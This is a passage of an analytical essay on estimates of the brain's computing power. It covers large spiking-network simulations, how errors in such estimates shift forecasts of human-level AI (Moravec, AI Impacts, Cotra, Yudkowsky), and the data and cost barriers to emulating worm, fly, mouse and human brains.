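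Storing it is feasible, at least for a network of this size. If the wiring stays fixed, the program can still regenerate each synapse's target and store only the weight. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion weights take 0.4 petabytes. A complete record of a learning synapse takes 24 bytes in NEST, or 2.4 petabytes for all 100 trillion, which LineShine could also hold. But only about 1.2 petabytes of that machine's memory is fast memory, and CerebroSim ran faster with its synapses there. With 10^15 synapses, the complete records would take 24 petabytes, more than twice the memory of the 18,432 nodes.

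The program would also have to write to memory, not just read from it, and many learning rules change a synapse when the receiving neuron fires as well as when a spike arrives. No published measurement of CerebroSim shows how this would affect its speed. The program would also need memory to store a measured wiring diagram.

### Measured costs against the estimates

To compare these runs with the earlier estimates, we need the number of operations per simulated second. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFlop/s for about 2,900 seconds, or roughly 7 × 10^19 operations in total, but Feng and colleagues don't say how many seconds of brain activity the run simulated.

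If the simulation had run faster than a real brain, they would surely have said so. The likely minimum is therefore the figure for real time, 2.4 × 10^16 operations per simulated second. That figure rises in proportion to how much slower than real time the simulation ran. If it ran 65 times slower, as the Fudan network did, it covered about 45 seconds of activity and needed 1.6 × 10^18 operations for each. If it covered only one second, that second took all 7 × 10^19 operations.

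The figures in the Fudan papers give a maximum instead. Lu and colleagues measured a GPU's arithmetic speed during each stage of the calculation, and the fastest stage reached 0.15 trillion FLOP/s. If all 14,012 GPUs had kept up that speed for the 65 seconds it took to simulate one second, they would have done about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 PFLOP/s for the mouse cortex, which comes to 2.3 × 10^17 operations over 32 seconds.

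The last column of the table gives the theoretical peak speed a machine would need to run each network in real time. This assumes that it would use its hardware no more efficiently than the machine that ran the simulation, and that its speed would increase in proportion to the number of nodes. The figure for Fugaku uses its speed of 4 × 10^17 operations per second, from SciTechDaily.

| Network | Operations per simulated second | Peak FLOP/s for real time |
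|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 7 spikes per second | At most 1.4 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^18 |
| CerebroSim, if it ran in real time | 2.4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^18 |
| CerebroSim, if 65 times slower | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Mouse cortex | 2.3 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Mouse cortex, scaled to 86 billion neurons | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

The networks of simple neurons need computing power near the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or somewhat above it, and well inside the retina-based range of 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The agreement with Carlsmith is not very surprising, because the method behind that range assumes much the same kind of neuron as these programs simulate. The agreement with the retina-based estimate is also weak evidence, because its range is so wide that a result would be unlikely to fall outside it.

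A low firing rate also saves less computing time than the number of synapse events suggests. When the Fudan network's firing rate fell from 30 to 7 spikes per second, the time per simulated second fell only from 119 seconds to 65. If that trend continued, a simulated second with no spikes would still take about 50 seconds, because the program updates every neuron at every time step whether or not spikes arrive. At the brain's likely average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the simulation would run only slightly faster than it did at 7.

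Wang and Aimone make a more optimistic comparison. They point out that the Fudan network had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exascale machine (one that can do 10^18 FLOP/s), so today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that ten times as many synapses need about nine times as much hardware. But Wang and Aimone's comparison leaves out speed. The simulation on the exascale machine would run about 65 times slower than a brain, and they themselves want simulations that run much faster than real time, to study illnesses that develop over months.

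They also expect that adding learning and realistic branches could make neurons, not synapses, the main computing load. The mouse cortex simulation supports their expectation about branches. It needed about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron per simulated second, at least 16,000 times as many as the Fudan network. The mouse figure is close to the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s needed by the network that reproduced a single detailed cortical neuron in 2020. For a 100,000-fold increase in size, the scaling exponent would have to be about 1.84 instead of 1 to raise an estimate as much as this change in the neuron model does.

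## Turning the estimate into a date

A forecaster who wants a date from an estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that computers improve at a steady rate and works out when they will reach the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by a factor f, the date is wrong by

doubling time × log₂ f

where log₂ f is the number of doublings that make up the factor. A factor of 10 takes about 3.3 doublings, 1,000 takes 10 and 100,000 takes 16.6. Computers doubled in capacity about every two years for decades after the Second World War, according to Moravec. At that rate, these errors move the date by about 7, 20 and 33 years.

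Current doubling times depend on which quantity is being measured. The research group Epoch AI publishes several in *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026.

| What grows | Doubling time | Years for f = 10 | Years for f = 1,000 | Years for f = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer capacity, older rule | 2 years | 7 | 20 | 33 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 6 | 17 | 28 |
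| Largest AI data center, since August 2024 | 7 months | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 1.4 | 4 | 7 |

Epoch AI puts the doubling time of price-performance between 1.4 and 2.3 years, so a 1,000-fold error in the computing estimate could shift the date by 14 to 23 years. Growth was also uneven. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled once a new generation of chips dominated the market.

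At 1.7 years per doubling, the scaling exponent of 1.02 in CerebroSim's measurements delays the date by about seven months over a 100,000-fold increase in size, compared with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 1.1 delays it by nearly three years, and an exponent of 1.5 by 14 years. The full range of retina-based totals, from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, spreads the possible dates over 45 years.

The largest machines have already passed most of that range. Epoch AI measures data centers in H100s, an Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The table compares using the largest machines with waiting until $1,000 of AI chips can do the job, assuming that the 1.7-year doubling continues and that the chips run at their peak speed.

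| Estimate for the brain | H100s needed | When $1,000 of chips is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14, Moravec's figure | 0.1 | 2026 |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 1 | About 2032 |
| 10^17, top of the synapse count | 100 | About 2043 |
| 10^20, top of the retina-based range | 100,000 | About 2060 |

Colossus 1, a data center with 100,000 H100s, already existed in September 2024. The same estimate therefore gives dates 36 years apart, depending on how much someone is willing to spend.

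### Spending instead of waiting

A buyer who needs 1,000 times more computing can wait for ten doublings in performance per dollar or spend 1,000 times more now. AI companies have mostly spent more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost doubled. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Spending's share is nearly the same for training, where the computing used grows fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold.

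This growth can't continue indefinitely. On these trends, the leading machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would increase only through better price-performance, and a 1,000-fold increase would again take 17 years instead of six.

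Known building plans suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Growth to that level from 1.5 million in November 2026 would mean doubling about every 11 months. A bigger site could surpass Hyperion by then, but gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so it would probably have to be under construction already.

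### Slower doublings for memory and communication

All of these dates are based on arithmetic alone. If the estimate also includes storing and moving data, dating it requires separate doubling times for memory and communication, which are longer.

Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Arithmetic speed therefore doubled about every 1.6 years and memory bandwidth about every 2.4, so a 1,000-fold error in the computing estimate shifts the date by 16 years if arithmetic speed is the limit and 24 if memory bandwidth is. On the 20-year trend in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), bandwidth between chips doubles about every four years, so if that is the limit, the same error shifts the date by 41 years.

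The gap has persisted in newer chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold. Buying more chips can compensate for slow memory, but the buyer also pays for arithmetic capacity that sits idle and needs more links between chips.

Memory has recently become more expensive. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips use, cost 35% more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023, and the prices of all kinds of memory surged in 2026. The capacity of ordinary memory chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling has taken more than ten. A forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar could therefore be decades too early for a program that has to hold petabytes of synapse data.

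Hardware analysts have begun to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates hardware for running AI on all three.

### Moravec's $1,000 machine

In 1998, Moravec forecast that the brain's 100 million MIPS would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

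Moravec's forecast was almost exactly right for arithmetic. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. At that price, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, close to the 10^14 he had forecast. This comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because the price excludes the rest of the computer and an AI chip reaches its peak speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose machine.

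Moravec was much too optimistic about memory. He noticed that computers tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total, which gave the brain the same ratio. But the ratio didn't last. An H100 has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Moravec's 100 terabytes would take 1,250 of them and cost about $32 million. Slower memory would be cheaper, but nobody can buy 100 terabytes of working memory for $1,000.

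AI improved dramatically in the 2020s, but not because cheap machines had matched the brain's computing power. Moravec thought supercomputers would have more than enough power within about ten years, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Companies have since built data centers costing tens of billions of dollars to train AI. A trained system can serve millions of people, so its value is not limited to one person's wages.

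Moravec partly foresaw this. He predicted that big computers at a factory would train robots' programs, which the manufacturer would copy into many cheaper machines. He suggested that the factory's computers might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's. Colossus 2 has about 15 million times the arithmetic speed of his brain-equivalent machine.

An earlier forecast by Moravec was less accurate. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) reports that his 1988 book predicted supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, with human-level AI arriving around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

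### The price of brain-level communication

The forecast by AI Impacts, from around 2015, used the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. It multiplied the brain's 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS by a price of $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, which gave $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It then asked when this would fall below $100 an hour, so that the hardware could compete with a well-paid person. Assuming that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, the low figure needed

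4 × log₁₀(4,700 ÷ 100) = 6.7 years

and the high figure needed 12.9. AI Impacts gave its best guess as seven to fourteen years, or about 2022 to 2029, and called it highly uncertain.

AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar doubles every 1.2 years, which looks too fast. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes notes that the TEPS record rose from 2.4 × 10^13 in 2014 to 10^14 in 2021, a doubling time of 3.4 years. If prices had improved only as fast as the record, the wait would be 19 to 36 years. But the record depends on what governments choose to build, so it's a poor guide to prices.

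Memory bandwidth allows a rough check. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, or around $1 an hour over three years, so $100 an hour paid for about 100 of them. Together they can read about 3 × 10^14 bytes per second. If each synapse event means reading a 16-byte record, the low estimate of the brain's TEPS requires almost exactly that much bandwidth, and the high estimate requires 34 times as much. The low end of the forecast may therefore have come true by 2025, ignoring the inefficiency of scattered reads and the overhead of links between chips. Both slow the simulation, so the real date is probably later.

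AI also advanced before computers reached this threshold. Chips running today's language models read the parameters from memory in long, regular runs, which is far more efficient than the scattered reads needed to simulate a randomly connected network.

### From running to training

Moravec's and AI Impacts' figures are both for running a finished program, not for producing it. If the program learns from data, this training can take far more computing than running a single copy ever does. Training is measured as a one-off total in FLOP, while running the program takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as it works.

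Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy focused on training. It forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's, would arrive. She used facts about biology to estimate how much training such a system might need, then used trends in chip prices, budgets and algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

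The simplest of her methods is the lifetime anchor. It treats growing up as a training run and multiplies Carlsmith's estimate for the brain by 30 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

In 2019 that much computing cost about $10 million. Cotra then multiplied the computing estimate by about 1,000, because she expected human engineers to be less efficient than evolution, and gave the method only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One reason was that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used 10^23 FLOP. If 10^24 FLOP or somewhat more were enough for transformative AI, several companies could have afforded that much computing and would presumably have built such an AI.

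Byrnes thinks this is a weak reason if the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, because companies can't run an algorithm they don't have. He also argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate is already for the computing power needed to do the brain's work on a chip, so it includes the difference between neurons and silicon. That seems right for hardware, but it doesn't address Cotra's other point, that artificial networks need much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, unless the undiscovered algorithm also learns from as little data as people do.

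An error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s changes the lifetime anchor by the same factor. If the brain needs 100 times more FLOP/s than estimated, the training run needs 100 times more compute, and the date moves by the time 6.6 doublings take. Cotra put most of the weight on other anchors, which use the brain estimate to set the size of an artificial network and then estimate how many examples the network needs. If a network f times larger also needs f times as many examples, the error counts twice, so training compute rises by a factor of f² and the shift in years doubles.

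In practice, growth rates mattered more than any of this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares the forecast with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved threefold annually rather than by the roughly 30% she expected. She based that figure largely on one paper about image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model.

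Alexander describes the gap the forecast had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The mistake about growth therefore shifted the date by ten years, while a 1,000-fold mistake in the amount of training needed shifts it by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. The formula for converting errors into years is also vulnerable to mistakes about growth, because it treats the doubling time as known.

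### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He makes his case through an imagined dialogue in which Moravec defends the 1988 forecast by saying that an error of three orders of magnitude is "just 10 years of Moore's Law", which assumes a doubling every year. Yudkowsky's answer is that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
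- how much people know about building AI
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge

Only the first appears on a graph. The third falls as knowledge grows, and a fact about the brain tells us little about it, because evolution built the brain by methods unlike an engineer's. He compares the forecast to arguing that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. That argument is absurd because brains and chips use energy so differently, and he expects that they use computation differently too.

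The comparison with energy is not quite fair to part-to-whole extrapolation. A program that does the retina's job is used to measure how much computing a chip needs for one part of the brain's work, so the method doesn't assume that brains and chips use computing in the same way. But the measurement changes with the programmer's knowledge, as Yudkowsky would predict. Moravec's edge detector and the networks that predict spikes differ in the computing they need by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and researchers could probably make the networks much more efficient.

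There is also direct evidence that hardware requirements fall quickly once a technology works. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Hardware price-performance improved only 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall came from better software, smaller models and competition. The amount of hardware needed for human-level AI may likewise fall faster than hardware improves, which would make earlier estimates of it outdated.

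Cotra defended her method as giving something like an upper limit on the date. By the time one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A brain-based figure can therefore be informative even if nobody builds AI that way. This defence works only if the expensive route would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that networks like those of 2020 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large they became.

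On that point, events have supported Cotra. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more computing, without the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He also reports that correcting the growth rates in an updated version of Cotra's model moves its date for human-level AI to 2030. But he says Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before the 2050s, and that it is still hard to tell whether the anchors worked or Cotra was lucky.

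*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method stands, that estimating the computing required is the hard part, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model, but he improved it mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates.

The success Alexander describes is better evidence for extrapolating the growth of computing than for the brain estimate. When effective computing grows more than tenfold a year, estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 give dates less than three years apart, so a forecast can be roughly right even if the brain estimate is poor.

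### What current AI systems use

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this with the computation in a 30-year human lifetime, without Cotra's factor of 1,000.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Computing in a lifetime (FLOP) | Grok 4's training in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
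| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^20 | 10^29 | 1/200 |

If a lifetime of brain activity takes 10^24 FLOP, Colossus 2 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 minutes at peak speed. Unless the brain needs far more than 10^17 FLOP/s, a lack of training compute doesn't explain why current systems still fall short of people in some ways. A forecaster who thinks the brain needs 10^20 FLOP/s could still say that no training run has matched one lifetime. Training runs are growing fivefold a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in a little over three years.

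Running a model takes far less. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s. At two operations per parameter, producing one token (here a piece of a word) takes 3.2 × 10^12 operations. The chips could do that arithmetic in 0.05 milliseconds, but reading all the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so a single user gets about 37 tokens a second. At that rate, the chips do 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which happens to be close to Moravec's figure for the brain. Companies avoid wasting the chips by answering many users at once, so each read from memory serves all of them.

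This doesn't confirm Moravec's estimate. The model size is only an example, and many newer models use just a fraction of their parameters for each token. A language model also does only some of what a brain does, so getting a whole-brain figure from it requires guessing what share of the brain does the same work. The same problem made the image classifiers so hard to use.

Such a model does show how much computing is enough for particular tasks. By early 2026, according to Alexander, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were making progress on those that take hours. If systems of roughly this size can do a task, the task doesn't require 10^17 FLOP/s, however much the brain uses for it. The same holds for memory. The example model occupies 1.6 terabytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store 10^14 synapses at 16 bytes each. Either most of what those synapses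 store has little to do with these tasks, or the brain stores the relevant information much less compactly than the model does.

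## How much the correction matters for an AI built on brain emulation

The corrections for connections, memory and messages change the arrival date of an AI built by emulation only if computing power is the limiting factor. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain emulations is currently a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

### What an emulation needs besides a computer

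To emulate a brain, researchers need a wiring diagram, rules for how its parts behave, and recordings of the living brain at work.

The wiring diagram, or connectome, comes from a dead brain. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but little about the chemicals and receptors that determine what each connection does.

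The rules describe how a neuron responds to its inputs and how a synapse changes with use. Schons, the leader of the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters. Rules for learning are especially hard to work out because mapping a brain destroys it. Nobody can map one, let the animal learn something and map it again.

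Modellers use some recordings to set the parameters and keep others back to test the finished model. Ideally a recording would cover every neuron, catch every spike and last for hours, but nobody has managed this for any animal. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) with estimates of recording coverage from Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Largest share of neurons in one recording | What the models do |
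|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete | About 50% | Crawl |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Complete images, unfinished tracing | About 80% | Hold position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | About 1% | Reproduce feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 cubic millimetre | 1% to 2% | Reproduce activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre | Almost none | Run at full size without real wiring |

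Even the fish's 80% comes with low time resolution. One of the best recordings covers more than 70,000 neurons for two hours, but at only about one image per second, which is far too slow to detect single spikes.

### Regions cut off from the rest of the brain

Modelling a single brain region poses a part-to-whole problem much like the one in estimating computing power. The modeller must substitute for the signals the region gets from the rest of the brain, and any fault in the substitute can be hidden in the model's parameters.

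Suppose half of a neuron's excitation comes from its own patch of cortex and half from distant regions. A modeller who leaves out the distant half can still pass a test against the neuron's recorded firing rate by doubling the strength of the local synapses. But if someone later connects the model to the rest of the brain, the neuron gets 1.5 times as much excitation as it should, and the patch's feedback onto itself is twice as strong as it should be.

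Real models have needed such substitutes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Blue Brain Project simulation of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, containing 4.2 million neurons. The researchers injected noise into each cell to make up for missing outside synapses. The Allen Institute modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, so that the detailed neurons wouldn't sit at an artificial edge. A separate program imitated the input from the eyes. The model reproduced several features of the neurons' firing, but a later study found that its electrical currents didn't match recordings. The researchers had to adjust the connection strengths and add feedback connections.

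Modelling more tissue helps only if there is enough data to support the larger model. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the Fugaku simulation of a mouse cortex still lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave) and a detailed representation of the senses. Adding these would require much more data than anyone has.

### The worm that nobody has emulated

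The region problem mostly disappears if the model covers a whole animal, and *C. elegans* is small enough for that. Its neurons need very little computing to run. Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could have handled about 2,000 simple digital neurons. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running a worm simulation on a chip designed for spiking networks. Even if each neuron needed 1,000 times more computing than Schons assumes, a single modern graphics chip would be enough.

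Yet there is still no full working model. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in great detail and connects them to a virtual body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a model of one specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. The missing data are of several kinds:

- **Single cells.** BAAIWorm's builders checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons and set the others by grouping similar cells.
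- **Signals outside the wiring.** In one study, researchers stimulated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. The worm has genes for more than 300 small signalling proteins of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.
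- **Differences between worms.** As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.
- **Activity.** The best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

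One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The networks could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, at roughly 0.7 seconds per step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly more data improved the predictions, that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. Predicting nine times as far ahead would therefore take about 30 times as much data.

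The worm is good evidence that cheap hardware isn't enough, but weaker evidence that emulating larger brains is infeasible. Most of its neurons probably don't fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses. Schons points out that small animals can be harder to record from than large ones. Also, few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

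### Fly models and their successors

Researchers have got further with the fruit fly because they have better wiring data. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used a newly completed connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the same simple spiking model for every neuron and took the relative strengths of the connections from the connectome. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, setting it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

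With that single adjustment, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments, which suggests that the wiring alone explains a lot. But the predictions concern a few well-studied circuits, and the model leaves out learning and most chemical signalling. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a version of this model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon hadn't released the part that joins the model to the body. The fly in Eon's video stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

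The demonstration had its own part-to-whole problem. The map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the system instead links signals from the brain to movement patterns built into the body model. It also can't form long-term memories. (Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon and also a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which discloses his stake in the company.)

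In September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with the connections through the neck intact. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that the map has 166,700 neurons, took ten years to make and needed 44 person-years of proofreading. Two days after publication, a graduate student using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a simulation based on the map flying in the video game *Minecraft*.

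Many similar demonstrations followed. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at those whose code he could find. He concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single song and didn't work on others.

Researchers have also built on fly maps more carefully:

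- *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the wiring into the program that controls a walking virtual fly.
- *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from brain and nerve-cord wiring without any training.
- *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when the simulated nervous system drives engineered actuators, but that coordination needs stand-ins.

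*The cyborg fly* also cites *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body. This question is useful for any of these models, because if the wrong brain can make the body walk, then walking is poor evidence that the right brain is working properly.

None of this needs much hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) runs all 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip.

### What a wiring diagram costs

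Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse connectome becomes feasible at a budget of $1 billion and a human one at $100 billion. Those budgets come to about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron.

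Proofreading is the bottleneck because neurons in larger brains are longer and have more branches. Proofreading the fly brain took about 19 minutes per neuron. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and only on the part inside the sample. Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million working years.

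Proofreading time grows much faster with the number of neurons than computing does. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and each takes about 126 times as long to proofread, so the total hours grow as the number of neurons to the power 1.78. For CerebroSim's computing, the exponent was about 1.02.

Automation could quickly reduce the need for human proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of correct reconstructions to recognise what real neurons look like, cuts it by a factor of about 80. If that held for whole mouse neurons, the 1.4 million years of proofreading would fall to about 17,500. Other researchers give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software rarely confuses two of them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks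 a first mouse connectome could cost a few hundred million dollars or less.

For a human connectome, Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by 1,000 to get roughly $100 billion. This is a part-to-whole extrapolation with an exponent of 1, and the result again depends on whether it is scaled by neuron count or volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but nearly 3,000 times the volume, and imaging cost depends on volume.

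### Would more expensive computing delay emulation?

A 2019 paper, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to run spiking networks the size of a whole human brain. CerebroSim has since run one, but there is still no emulation of a mouse or a person.

The table compares the price of the chips with Schons's cost estimates for whole emulation projects. He estimates that emulating a brain with the simplest kind of neuron would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. The chip prices are based on $26,000 per GPU, the price of an H100 in 2025.

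| | Chips | Ten times as many | A thousand times as many | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish | $26,000 | $260,000 | $26 million | About $100 million |
| Mouse | $520,000 | $5.2 million | $520 million | About $1 billion |
| Human | $520 million | $5.2 billion | $520 billion | Tens of billions |

A tenfold increase stays within every budget, and a thousandfold increase exceeds only the one for a human brain, and only at 2025 prices. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, those $520 billion of chips will cost about $44 million by 2048. If memory is the limit and the amount a dollar buys doubles only every five years, they will still cost about $21 billion, enough to strain the project and perhaps delay it.

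Published dates differ in how much they depend on this.

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell classification, connectomics and activity recording to project a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain later than that. These dates are the most sensitive to hardware because they are for simulation, which needs less data than emulation. With simple neurons, even a thousandfold increase in the arithmetic required would hardly matter for the mouse. But neurons as detailed as those in the Fugaku simulation need at least 16,000 times as much arithmetic. On the same price trend, the chips to simulate a mouse brain with such neurons would cost about $210 million in 2034, and a further tenfold increase in arithmetic could plausibly delay the simulation by six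 years.

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. Computing power hardly affects these dates, since he thinks they depend mainly on data and funding.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute put human emulation "a few decades away" and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and fish. This isn't independent support, because Arkhipov co-wrote the report that Schons led. The institute adds that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might have to fill gaps by inferring what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. If emulation needed ten times as much computing power, a date this vague wouldn't change, and a thousandfold increase would matter only if hardware became the slowest step.

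In a survey of neuroscientists published as *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent expected emulations of a worm in 2045, a mouse in 2065 and a human in 2125. Needing a thousand times more computing power wouldn't delay the worm emulation, so people who expect to wait until 2045 for it must think something other than computing power is missing.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly announcement, or by early 2028. It's hard to see where the wiring diagram would come from, since the main American programme aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then.

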